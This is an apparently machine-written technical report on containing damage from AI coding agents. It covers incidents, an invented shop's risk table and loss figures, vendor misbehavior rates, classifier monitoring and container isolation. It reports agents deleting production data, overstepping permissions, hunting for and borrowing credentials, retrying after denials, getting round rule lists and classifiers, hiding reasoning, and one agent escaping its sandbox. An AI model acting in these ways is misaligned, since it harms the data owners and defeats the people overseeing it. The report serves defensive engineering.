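This story comes from one Reddit user, and the later reports add little independent evidence. One report in the AI Incident Database dates the event to early August, but Antipov and Madden had both written about it by July 30. Madden's account of the shadow database is good evidence that the accident could happen as described, but Prisma was also promoting a new version that has no shadow database.

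Railway's remedy, a soft delete on volumes, wouldn't have helped here because the volume lost its contents but wasn't itself deleted. A list of forbidden commands might also have missed the danger, because the harm came from one setting of a command that looks safe.

Abdelwahab claims that agents tend to carry on after a mistake and sometimes make it worse. Antipov reports that in this case the agent stopped to check for damage and then told the developer it had destroyed the database. One report isn't enough to show how agents usually behave, but a team can start recovery sooner if the agent reports the loss.

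### The AWS outage of December 2025

A third way an agent can reach production is through the access of the person who starts it. On February 20, 2026, Reuters cited a Financial Times report that an AWS system used by customers had been interrupted for 13 hours in December. According to the report, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes, and it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* notes that the newspaper relied on four sources. One of them, a senior AWS employee, said there had been at least two outages and called them "small but entirely foreseeable".

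Amazon publicly rejected the report. It attributed the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and argued that the same thing could happen with any tool or manual action. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers their AWS spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer had asked about it. Amazon also called the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". It did add safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production.

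Amazon disputes the cause and the scale in its statement, but doesn't address whether Kiro deleted the environment. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* reports that Amazon called the involvement of AI tools "a coincidence" and said that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The two versions are therefore compatible on the main point, which is that an engineer had too much access and an AI tool working with that access was involved in the interruption.

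Teams with per-task environments delete and recreate them all day. If the agent's role also covers production, the same routine becomes an outage.

### Listing what is in reach

Before an agent begins work on the orders service, the team can start tracing its reach by opening a shell in the web container, as the user the agent will run as, and listing every credential that user can read. Credentials can be in environment variables (settings a program receives when it starts), configuration files, the repository's history and files left behind by command-line tools. If the agent will run on a developer's laptop and connect to staging from there, the team needs to search the laptop too.

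The team should note beside each credential what it permits, which can differ widely from the purpose it was created for. PocketOS, for example, would have described its token as "for web domains". One fairly safe check is to list volumes with a management token. If production volumes appear, the token reaches beyond staging, and the team should look up whether it can delete as well as read. An empty list proves less, since the token may have permissions that this request doesn't reveal.

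A credential is useful only if the agent can contact the service that accepts it, so the team next lists the network routes out of the container. From inside it, they try to connect to the production database, the production queue, the management API, the payment provider and an ordinary website. Blocking the production database isn't enough, because the management API usually has a public address and a container with open internet access can send it a deletion request.

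A mistake in staging can damage production without a production credential if the two environments share a resource. The team should check where each environment keeps its volumes and backups, which payment accounts it uses, and which image registry its servers fetch container images from. If a staging build can overwrite the image that production will use next, a bad build can break a production release. A backup's location matters because one mistake may destroy both the backup and the original data. Crane complained that Railway's backups were a copy "in the same blast radius as the original".

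For each credential, route and shared resource, the team then lists every operation that could delete, overwrite or send something. Command names can mislead, as the Prisma case shows, so the team reads what each command does with its settings. It also records what else would disappear, such as the backups that go with a volume, and whether the operation takes effect at once. A confirmation prompt shouldn't count as protection if the agent can skip it. Madden points out that when a command-line tool blocks a risky action and no person is present, its error message often includes the option that overrides the block. He links this to a case in which a request about one database field led to the deletion of 87 tables because a settings file pointed to production.

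Finally, the team records how long it would take to restore what each operation destroys and how much data would be permanently lost. These figures should come from a practice restore. The age of the newest usable backup determines the data loss, and PocketOS's was three months old during the first weekend. If recovery depends on the provider's goodwill, the team should record "unknown".

### The table for the orders service

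This version of the invented shop copies each database every night, and a separate company stores the production copy under credentials that staging doesn't have. The table lists everything a careful search might find, including two things the agent shouldn't have. All the times are invented.

| Within the agent's reach | Destructive operation | What it damages | Time to restore | Data lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
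| Shell in the staging web container | Delete files or stop the program | The staging checkout | 5 minutes, from the image | Edits not yet committed |
| Staging database password | Drop tables, or change and delete rows | Staging orders | 1 hour, from last night's copy | Up to a day of test orders |
| Staging queue | Empty it or add false messages | Test emails waiting to be sent | 10 minutes | The waiting messages |
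| Payment provider's test key | Create charges and refunds | Records in a test account that other staging copies share | No restore possible | None, but the records no longer match the orders |
| Network route to the production database | None with the staging password | Nothing, unless a production password is also readable | Not applicable | None |
| Permission to upload to the shared image registry | Overwrite the image meant for production | The next production release | 30 minutes, by rebuilding from committed code | None, if the bad image changes no data |
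| Management token limited to staging | Delete staging volumes and containers | All of staging | 2 hours | Up to a day of staging data |
| Management token for the whole account | Delete any volume, including production's | The live shop, and any backups kept with the volume | 8 hours, from the outside copy | Up to a day of real orders |

The team would lose an hour or two to most of these accidents. A mistake made with the registry permission or the account-wide token, however, could damage the live shop. The agent needs neither to repair the checkout, so the team can remove both before the task begins. The network route to the production database is harmless only as long as the agent doesn't find a production password, so the team should close it too.

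### Putting a cost on it

To compare these risks, the team can add up the expected loss:

Expected loss = the sum, over all actions, of probability × (downtime cost + cost of unrecoverable data)

The table supplies most of this. The restore time multiplied by the hourly cost gives the downtime cost, and the last column shows what the team would have to recreate or do without. The probability has to come from measured error rates, which the next part of the report covers. The probabilities used here are invented, as are the prices.

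Suppose the shop's agents carry out 40 tasks a day for 250 working days, or 10,000 tasks a year, and that in one task out of 10,000 an agent mistakenly asks the management API to delete a database volume. The shop should then expect one such request a year. Suppose also that four out of five of these requests are for the staging volume and one is for the production volume.

If the staging volume is lost, four developers each wait two hours at 60 dollars an hour, which costs 480 dollars. Recreating the lost test data takes another hour of work, bringing the total to 540 dollars.

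If the production volume is lost, the shop closes for eight hours and loses 1,000 dollars an hour, which comes to 8,000 dollars. The nightly copy is on average 12 hours old, so at 20 orders an hour it is missing 240 orders. Tracing or refunding each one costs 30 dollars, which adds 7,200 dollars. The total is 15,200 dollars.

With a token limited to staging, the API refuses any request to delete the production volume, so only the staging deletions cost anything:

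0.8 × 540 = 432 dollars a year

With an account-wide token, both kinds of request succeed:

(0.8 × 540) + (0.2 × 15,200) = 3,472 dollars a year

The agent makes the same mistakes in both cases, but the wider token makes them eight times as expensive. The result also depends heavily on how the shop recovers, so the next table varies only the recovery of the production database.

| Token and recovery | Cost of one request to delete the production volume | Expected loss per year |
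|---|---|---|
| Staging-only token | 0 dollars, because the API refuses it | 432 dollars |
| Account-wide token, soft delete undone within an hour | 1,000 dollars | 632 dollars |
| Account-wide token, nightly outside copy | 15,200 dollars | 3,472 dollars |
| Account-wide token, newest usable backup three months old | 1,304,000 dollars | 261,232 dollars |

In the last row, the shop has lost 43,200 orders. A backup that old does far more harm than eight hours of downtime, so a shop in this position should fix its backups even if it also plans to narrow the token's permissions.

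The soft delete's figure is almost as good as the narrow token's, but it holds only if someone notices the deletion at once. People would soon notice a missing orders database but might overlook a missing volume of old invoices. If an agent deleted the invoices at six on a Friday evening, a 48-hour window would close before anyone came back to work on Monday. As the Prisma case shows, a soft delete on volumes also doesn't protect tables that an agent drops with a database password.

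Expected loss has two weaknesses as a guide. Under these assumptions, an account-wide token leads to a production deletion about once in five years, so any given year has roughly an 82% chance of passing without one. A year without a deletion is therefore very weak evidence that the shop's setup is safe. Averaging also spreads a loss of 1.3 million dollars into manageable yearly costs, although a small shop might not survive the loss when it happens. The team should also set a limit on the worst single loss and remove any access that could exceed it.

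The formula also counts only the costs the team includes. Much of the work after the PocketOS deletion fell on rental firms that had no part in choosing the agent, the token or the hosting company. The data was fully recovered three days later, but the firms had already lost their Saturday. A company whose customers depend on its data should add their losses to the cost of each hour.

The comparison between the two tokens also assumes that the agent gives up when the API refuses its request. PocketOS's agent went looking for another token after a credential problem. If the shop issues a staging-only token but leaves an account-wide one in a forgotten file, its expected loss may be much closer to 3,472 dollars than to 432.

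## How often agents take damaging actions, and how many are stopped

The expected loss for the orders service was based on an invented probability that an agent would ask the management API to delete a volume. The best public evidence on real probabilities comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both sell coding agents and monitor how their own employees use them. Both companies have also described individual mistakes, which helps explain what is counted in the rates.

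### Five causes of damage

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* draws on an internal log of incidents with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a family of models released in July, includes cases that automated monitoring found in employees' work. Most of the mistakes in these two sources have at least one of five causes.

An agent can pick the wrong target. An OpenAI employee authorized GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model, to delete three named virtual machines. When Sol couldn't find them, it chose three others without asking, killed the programs running on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one machine might be lost. At Anthropic, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have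 belonged to someone else.

Agents also read tasks too broadly. One Anthropic user asked an agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work in a code repository). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the local ones. Another agent reran a failed deployment with an option that skipped the safety check. OpenAI attributes much of Sol's misbehavior to eagerness to finish and a tendency to treat anything not explicitly forbidden as allowed.

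An agent may mistake a shared resource for a test-only one. Anthropic classes this as an honest mistake about the blast radius, as opposed to overeagerness, where the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. The two are hard to tell apart afterwards. Anthropic attributes the attempted migrations against a production database in its log to overeagerness, but doesn't say what the agent thought the database was.

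Both companies' records include agents borrowing a credential to get past an error, as the PocketOS agent did. After an authentication error, an agent at Anthropic began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. At OpenAI, a job on a remote machine couldn't read its cloud files, so Sol searched hidden credential stores, copied access tokens to that machine and restarted the job. The user had asked Sol to keep the job running but hadn't authorized it to move credentials between machines.

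A cleanup can delete other people's work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (groups of containers in Kubernetes) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automated check blocked the commands. On shared staging, an agent could similarly empty a message queue before its own test and delete a colleague's messages.

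In July 2026, users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reported that Sol had deleted their files. OpenAI traced the deletions to HOME, an environment variable that gives the location of a user's home directory. Sol tried to point HOME at a temporary directory, then deleted the real home directory by mistake. According to OpenAI, this happened when users had given the agent full access, which removes the usual limits on where it can write. The company instructed Codex not to reuse system variables in this way, strengthened its checks on risky deletions and added safety training. OpenAI had warned in the system card that Sol could be careless with destructive actions, but hadn't described this particular mistake. Vaughan (2026) argues in *The Agentic Blast Radius* that the card had predicted the problem.

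The cause of a mistake affects how easily a check can catch it. A search through configuration files for tokens looks suspicious in the agent's commands. A command to delete the wrong volume looks like a command to delete the right one, so a reviewer has to know which volume the user meant.

### OpenAI's test of destructive actions

OpenAI noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during the run. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes how the company responded by training the model with a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarding the model if it didn't undo them. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions, with 1 as a perfect score.

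| Model | Avoided destructive actions | Avoided them and completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | Not reported |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | Not reported |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | Not reported |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | Not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports the three scores from GPT-5.2-Codex to GPT-5.4 Thinking, and the last four rows come from the GPT-5.6 card. The large gain came with GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI trained on conflicting edits. The blogger thezvi, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, welcomes the rise from 66% to 88% but points out that the model still fails to avoid destruction in 12% of cases.

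The scores have fallen slightly since then, but part of the drop may come from a change in method. OpenAI had tested and released earlier models with extra instructions to be cautious, and it trained the GPT-5.6 models to work without them. The last column also matters, because an agent can avoid damage by changing nothing. Sol left the user's data intact in 83% of attempts, but it both preserved the data and completed the task in only 44%.

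OpenAI also ran a harder test, in which the agent had to undo its own changes after a long run and leave the user's work alone. GPT-5.3-Codex preserved the user's work in 8% of attempts, despite scoring 0.88 on the standard test. GPT-5.4 Thinking preserved it in 53% of attempts, but undid its own changes perfectly in 18%. For a staging team, giving each task its own copy of the environment and deleting it afterwards is therefore safer than asking an agent to "put everything back" at the end of a long session in a shared one.

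### Rates in simulated coding work

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) estimates how often an agent misbehaves in ordinary work by using past conversations between employees and Codex. OpenAI removed the last turn of each conversation and had a model generate a new one. The model could issue commands as usual, but another language model supplied the results, sometimes after running code in a reconstructed copy of the workspace. An automated monitor then graded the new turn for misaligned behavior on a severity scale from 0 to 4.

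Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would be unlikely to expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval, disabling monitoring or uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service. Severity 4 requires a broader misaligned plan, and the monitor flagged no such case in these runs. On the same 54,218 tasks, the results at severity 3 were:

- GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 flags, or 0.135%, about one in 740 tasks.
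- GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags, or 0.063%, about one in 1,600 tasks.

The difference is too large to be chance alone, but with so few flags the exact rates are uncertain. If OpenAI repeated the Astra run on similar tasks, the number of flags could easily fall anywhere from the mid-twenties to the high forties. In a separate comparison on 50,319 tasks, the rate was 0.083% for GPT-6 Sol, a later model, and 0.131% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

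Flagged actions don't always cause damage. In one simulated case, an employee asked Astra to add fake users to a staging workspace. The application rejected the request, so Astra used an administrative connection to write the memberships directly to the database. The fake users may not have harmed anyone, but Astra had bypassed an access control without approval. In another case, Astra took a secret token from a running service's settings and used it to read messages. Astra had more flags for credential searching than Sol, although it had fewer flags overall.

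Some of Astra's apparent improvement could be misbehavior that the monitor missed. The monitor judged models by their chain of thought, the reasoning text they write before acting, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. But OpenAI found that highly destructive actions are usually obvious from the commands alone, so the monitor is more likely to have missed subtle misbehavior than a deleted database. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags than Sol.

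Vaughan gives much lower figures from a preview version of the GPT-5.6 card published in June, with destructive behavior at 0.019% for Sol and 0.003% for GPT-5.5. The September rate for Sol is seven times as high, but by then OpenAI had expanded the monitor from six categories of misbehavior to eleven, and "destructive behavior" may cover less than severity 3 as a whole. The figures are useful for comparing models within one experiment, but we can't conclude from them that Sol became seven times worse between June and September.

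### Why a test score isn't a rate per task

GPT-5.6 Sol failed to avoid destruction in 17% of attempts on the overwriting test and was given severity-3 flags in 0.135% of simulated coding tasks. In a third test, set in workplace applications such as email and project management, it took a destructive action in 2.9% of attempts. These rates can't be compared directly because each set of tasks presents a different number of opportunities for damage.

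The overwriting test puts conflicting edits in the agent's way on purpose. Suppose that only one of the shop's tasks in 200 involves such a conflict and that an agent mishandles 17% of them. The damage rate from this cause would be:

0.005 × 0.17 = 0.00085, or 0.085% of tasks

The share of tasks with a conflict is an invented figure, and the test provides no evidence about it. The share would be higher on shared staging than in per-task environments, which would raise the damage rate even with the same model.

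The simulated tasks are closer to normal use, but they don't measure it directly either. OpenAI graded only the last turn of each conversation, whereas a long debugging task may have many turns where something can go wrong. The simulation is also imperfect. When a judge model was asked to pick the real transcript from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. OpenAI recommends the results as a signal about its internal use and warns that outside customers' work may differ.

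Another weakness of incident collections is that they don't show how often agents cause damage. Cyera, a security vendor, has counted 188 cases, but its count doesn't include the total number of tasks agents completed. The rate would be one in a thousand if they completed 188,000 tasks in the same period, and one in a million if they completed 188 million. People are also more likely to publicize a lost database than a lost test file, and a security vendor benefits when the problem looks large. A team can use such a collection to find kinds of mistakes it hasn't thought of, but can't use it in the loss formula.

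### Human approval and fixed rules

A team can check an agent's actions during a run by having a person approve them, applying fixed rules to commands, or having a second model judge each action.

When human approval is required, the agent waits for a person to approve or reject a command before running it. The person may know things that aren't in the transcript, such as which volume holds a colleague's test data. But the prompts come so often that people stop reading them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so this doesn't prove carelessness, but the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. People seem to pay more attention to one important decision than to many small ones.

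Telling the agent when it must ask for confirmation also helps. In the workplace tests, adding a written policy on which actions need the user's confirmation cut Sol's overall rate of misaligned outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, and its rate of destructive actions from 2.9% to 0.0%. Astra's overall rate was already low and changed little, from 3.4% to 3.0%. PocketOS also had written rules, but its agent still deleted the volume.

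Fixed rules allow or block commands that match a pattern. They are fast, cost almost nothing to run and produce the same result every time for the same command. thezvi observes that a handful of commands cause most of the big problems, including "rm -rf", which deletes a directory and everything in it, and "git reset --hard", which discards uncommitted changes. He suggests that the agent should stop and reconsider before using any of them, but acknowledges that it can get the same effect in other ways. For example, a rule against "rm -rf" doesn't stop a short Python program that deletes the same directory. An agent may use Python first without intending to evade the rule.

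Rules that allow commands can be just as ineffective at preventing damage. A user who is tired of prompts might allow every command that starts with "python", which lets the agent run any program it can write. Anthropic found that by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had created an allow rule for shell commands, and that rules this broad were common. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether.

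### How auto mode judges an action

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as an alternative to constant permission prompts. A classifier, which is a second language model, allows or blocks each risky action. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August, and an update dated October 22 announced its extension to most Claude apps. Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review.

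Many actions never reach the classifier. If Claude is repairing the shop's checkout, auto mode handles its actions as follows.

1. Claude reads the checkout code and searches for "currency". Fixed rules allow this, because reading and searching can't change anything.

2. It edits a file in the project directory. Auto mode allows this too without calling the classifier, on the grounds that the user can review the edit through version control.

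3. It issues a shell command to restart the web program. Shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project normally go to the classifier, unless the user has set a narrow rule that allows them. A fast first stage answers only yes or no, and Anthropic tuned it to block when in doubt.

4. If the first stage objects, a slower second stage considers the same information again and reasons about it before deciding.

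5. If the second stage also objects, Claude receives the refusal with a reason and instructions to find a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes to a person. If the agent is running unattended, the program stops.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and the results because they may contain planted instructions. The classifier checks whether the user authorized the action itself, not just whether it serves the user's goal. For example, a request to fix the checkout would not by itself authorize Claude to drop the orders table.

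The default rules block an agent from causing irreversible destruction, sending internal data to outside services, searching for usable credentials, disabling logs, and changing shared resources it didn't create. Exceptions allow routine steps, such as installing packages that the project already lists. In August, Anthropic added "hard denies" for actions that the classifier must never approve, even at the user's request. Organizations can add their own, for example to forbid deleting volumes.

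If Claude looks up the staging volumes and then asks to delete "vol-83", the classifier can't check whether that name came from the list or Claude made it up, because it doesn't receive the command results. Anthropic has since restored some context for particular cases. For example, the classifier now receives the repository's current status before a git command that could discard uncommitted work.

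### Misses and false alarms

For its March results, Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real commands from employees and 52 real overeager actions. The overeager actions came from sessions where someone had refused the action or a later review had flagged it.

| Stage | False alarms on ordinary commands | Misses on overeager actions |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

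The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% corresponds to about nine of the 52 actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be between 10% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, a user who wrote "clean up the PR" hadn't agreed to overwriting the code's shared history.

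The false alarm rate of 0.4% applies to each command, so a repair that takes 68 commands, the average number of steps that Fu and colleagues recorded, has about a 24% chance of at least one false alarm. This is tolerable because after a refusal, the agent usually only has to try again.

To compare auto mode with human approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no real effect.

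The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. That leaves 110 commands that got past both, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share stopped only from 89% to 89.6%. The testers also became less careful over time, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

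The experiment is good evidence that routine approval is a weak safeguard, but 13.6% probably understates how often a developer at work would stop a damaging command. The testers had no code or data of their own at stake. An engineer who sees a command to delete the company's database has much more reason to stop it, but might still approve it after dozens of other prompts that day. Anthropic also ran the comparison in support of its own product.

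The company found a similar pattern in real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so people with riskier work may have preferred manual approval. Because the sample contains only flagged sessions, neither percentage is a rate for ordinary use.

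Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, added synthetic attacks to transcripts of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, the miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never had access to some of those attacks, which suggests that the improvement was general. But deliberate attacks differ from an agent's ordinary mistakes, so the 7% doesn't replace the 17%.

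### What the classifier can't see

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than endless approval prompts. But he objects that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and that some harmful actions may be impossible for any such classifier to recognize. He imagines a third-party package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files before running the tests. The command looks like a normal part of testing, but the download program steals the user's data. Willison wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's results and prefers to run agents without access to anything that could cause serious harm.

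The classifier has the same blind spot when nobody is attacking. Say the shop's repository contains an old script called "reset-test-data", which empties whichever database is specified in the settings. If Claude writes such a script during the session, the classifier can examine it, because the text is part of Claude's command. If the script already existed, Claude sees its contents by reading the file, and auto mode removes the results of file reads from the classifier's input. The classifier may then have little more to judge by than the script's harmless-sounding name.

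Another limit is that an agent may keep trying after a refusal. OpenAI tested this by starting agents just after Auto-review had denied a request. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol tried to get around the denial in 5% of attempts, usually by sending a similar command, while Astra never did. When the obstacle was an ordinary warning or an access error, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of attempts and Astra in 19%. The shop's loss estimate assumes that an agent gives up once the API refuses its request. These results cast doubt on that assumption, although most of the situations had low stakes.

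OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announces that the company now monitors for misalignment whenever outside customers use Astra with tools. This monitoring could reveal a pattern that isn't obvious from any single command. But an alert that arrives after the agent has deleted a volume only helps the team start recovery sooner.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. For the orders service, the team could let auto mode handle restarts and test runs, and have people review only a few decisions, such as changing the structure of a shared database.

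### What these rates would mean for the shop

Suppose that 0.1% of the shop's agent tasks include a damaging action and that its agents complete 200 tasks a week. The 0.1% is invented. It happens to lie between OpenAI's simulated rates for Astra and Sol, but those count flags on a single turn. The chance that all 200 tasks pass safely is 0.999 multiplied by itself 200 times, so:

Chance of at least one damaging action in a week = 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ = 18%

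Expected number in a year = 200 × 52 × 0.001 = 10.4

The next table applies the published detection rates to those ten or so actions.

| Check | Share stopped | Damaging actions left per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10.4 |
| Human approval, as in the tester study | 13.6% | 9.0 |
| Auto mode, as on the 52 real overeager actions | 83% | 1.8 |
| Auto mode, as in the tester study | 89% | 1.1 |

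With 89% of damaging actions stopped, about one a year still gets through, and the chance of at least one in a given week falls from 18% to about 2%. How much damage it does still depends on what the agent can access.

The weekly percentages assume that tasks are independent, so that a mistake in one doesn't make a mistake in another more likely. That is doubtful when every agent runs the same model with the same instructions and settings. If someone renames a shared database so that it looks disposable, several agents may make the same mistake within a day. Ten damaging actions a year could then come in two groups of five. The yearly average would be the same, but only about one week in 25 would contain any damage.

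The classifier's misses may not be independent either. The 89% is an average over many kinds of dangerous command. If the shop's most common accident is running "reset-test-data" against the wrong database, and the classifier's input doesn't show what the script does, the classifier may miss that accident every time.

A shop can replace the invented 0.1% with its own records by counting every task and every damaging attempt, including those that a check blocked. Even if it sees no damaging attempts, it needs about 3,000 tasks to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. That takes 15 weeks at 200 tasks a week, and the count has to start again if the shop switches to a new model before then.

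## Confining the container and its credentials

In the estimate for the shop, about one damaging action a year gets past auto mode. How much damage it does depends on limits that hold even when no person or classifier recognizes the command as dangerous. Docker's *Your Laptop Is the New Production Environment* (2026) notes that a prompt can influence an agent's behavior, while the software that runs the agent can restrict it. Many developers work without such limits. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) reports an informal survey of 68 coding agent users, fewer than 40% of whom ran their agents in a sandbox.

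### What encloses a container

Docker builds a container from several Linux kernel features. Suppose the agent works in the orders service's web container, on a server that also runs the worker, database and queue.

Namespaces give the container its own list of processes, files and network connections. If the agent kills every Python process it can find, the web program stops, but the worker keeps running because its processes aren't on the container's list.

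Resource limits cap the memory, processor time and disk traffic that a container can use. A test script that places orders in an endless loop might fill the server's memory, which could make the database fail as well as the web application. If the web container has a memory limit, the kernel kills a program inside it when the container reaches that limit. Docker applies no memory limit unless the team sets one.

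Linux also divides the powers of root, the all-powerful user, into units called capabilities. Docker gives a container only a short list of these and recommends removing any that its programs don't need. An agent that becomes root inside such a container still can't attach one of the server's disks or load code into the kernel.

A system-call filter limits which requests a program can make to the kernel. According to Docker, its default filter, the reduced capabilities and AppArmor (a Linux access-control system) have together blocked a series of kernel bugs. Some of those bugs appeared after Linux began letting ordinary users make requests that previously only root could make. A container started in "privileged" mode loses this protection.

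Finally, the agent should run as an ordinary user who owns the checkout code and little else, so that it can edit the code but can't overwrite the container's system programs. Docker can also treat root inside a container as an ordinary user outside it, but this option is off by default.

These limits protect the server and the neighboring containers, but they don't stop the agent from using the database password to drop the orders table, because the web container is supposed to connect to the database. Protecting the data depends on the network rules and credentials described below.

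### How the enclosure can fail

All the containers on the server share its kernel. Moore and Zenla (2025) observe in *Goldilocks Isolation* that container escapes usually involve a kernel exploit, which can give the attacker access to the server and everything else on it. An agent is unlikely to exploit the kernel by accident, but it may install a package that contains malicious code. It may also find a way out itself. Prasakis cites an OpenAI agent that exploited a chain of vulnerabilities to leave its sandbox and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

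An agent can reach files outside its container through a mounted host directory, without any exploit. A developer might mount a home directory so that the agent can edit the code, forgetting that the directory also holds tokens saved by command-line tools. If the team mounts the server's root directory, the agent may be able to change any file on the server. Mounting only the project's directory is safer.

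Access to the container-control socket is just as dangerous. The Docker daemon, the background program that creates containers, accepts requests through this socket, which Red Hat discusses among Docker's attack surfaces. A team might mount the socket in the web container so that the agent can restart the worker. But the agent could then ask the daemon to start a new container with the server's whole filesystem attached. Because the daemon normally runs as root, this new container could bypass the limits on the web container. Mounting the socket read-only doesn't help, since the agent can still send requests through it. The team should instead provide a command that can only restart the worker.

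### Plain containers, gVisor and microVMs

One way a team can reduce its dependence on the shared kernel is to use gVisor, an open-source program that takes the kernel's place for the container. When the web program asks to open a file, gVisor intercepts the request and handles it in its own code, making only a limited set of requests to the real kernel. According to gVisor's documentation, an attacker would have to exploit both gVisor and the host's kernel to escape, and the two share no code. Moore and Zenla consider this weaker than a virtual machine because the host's kernel is still shared, but they work for a company that sells a virtual-machine product.

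The second is a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Firecracker, which AWS developed, creates microVMs with very few virtual devices, so there is less code to attack. Kata Containers runs each container inside a lightweight virtual machine while keeping the usual container tools. An attacker has to get through the virtual machine's kernel and then the software that runs the machine. This is the strongest of these boundaries, but Moore and Zenla point out that Firecracker relies on a part of the host's Linux kernel and that researchers have found attacks on both systems that exploit this.

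Khan (2026), in *Decomposing Docker Container Startup Performance*, measured how long Docker containers take to start on different disks. *Nanvix* (2026) measured the median time from a request to the first reply from a small web server that wasn't yet running.

| Arrangement | Source | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Docker | Moore and Zenla | 381 ms |
| Docker on a cloud hard disk | Khan | 1,157 ms |
| gVisor | *Nanvix* | 161 ms |
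| Firecracker | *Nanvix* | 1,055 ms |
| Firecracker, from a saved state | *Nanvix* | 69 ms |

The rows from different sources aren't comparable, so the table doesn't show that gVisor starts faster than Docker. Khan's own figures vary by a factor of two between a hard disk and a solid-state disk. AWS gives less than 125 ms for Firecracker on one of its servers, but the *Nanvix* figure includes setting up the network and starting the application. Kata can run on Firecracker or on Cloud Hypervisor, a similar program that took 1,048 ms in the same experiment, so Kata probably needs at least a second too. A second is less than 0.04% of a 45-minute debugging task, so start time should rarely decide the choice for staging.

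Compatibility matters more, because gVisor has to reproduce Linux's behavior and does not always do so correctly. *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) compared 74,379 software tests under gVisor and in plain containers. The pass rate was 86.78% in plain containers. Under gVisor it was 85.18% at first and 86.91% after the engineers fixed the problems they found, more than ten of which led to changes in gVisor itself. The final difference is too small to count as an advantage for gVisor.

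Before the fixes, one test failed because gVisor didn't support one way of copying files, and tmux, a common terminal program, kept a processor core 96.6% busy while idle. An agent could mistake failures like these for bugs in the checkout code. Tan and colleagues therefore rerun a failing command in a plain container before blaming the code or gVisor. For example, one build that kept failing under gVisor also failed in five of seven runs in a plain container.

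*Sandlock* (2026), which presents another sandboxing tool, warns that build tools with unusual system calls may work badly or slowly under gVisor. The slowdown is small for most agent work. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports an extra 2 to 5 ms per new connection, while the model takes 500 to 3,000 ms to respond. gVisor's compatibility list includes a 2026 version of Claude Code, but the list is described as a best effort.

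MicroVMs run an ordinary Linux kernel, so most software works unchanged, but they need hardware support for virtualization. Many cloud servers are themselves virtual machines and don't pass that support on. The alternative is to rent a whole physical machine, which can hold many microVMs. According to Moore and Zenla, this cost more than 4 dollars an hour at AWS in early 2025. Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project, recommends gVisor where hardware support for virtualization is missing and Kata where a team wants a separate kernel for each sandbox.

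For the orders service, the choice depends on what else is on the server. If each task gets its own disposable server with no powerful credentials on it, an agent that escapes from a plain container finds little of value there. If several tasks or teams share the server, the agent's container should run under gVisor or in a microVM.

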